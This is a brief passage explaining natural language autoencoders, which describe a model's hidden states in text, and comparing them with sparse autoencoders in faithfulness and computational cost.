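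Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, replace the sparse code with a text description of the hidden state. People can read the description directly, without working out what thousands of code entries mean. But a text may describe a hidden state incorrectly even if the state can be rebuilt accurately from it, just as an SAE can reconstruct hidden states well without having found the true features. Writing a description also takes far more computation than a weighted sum, so the method seems better suited to investigating a few suspicious cases than to monitoring all traffic.
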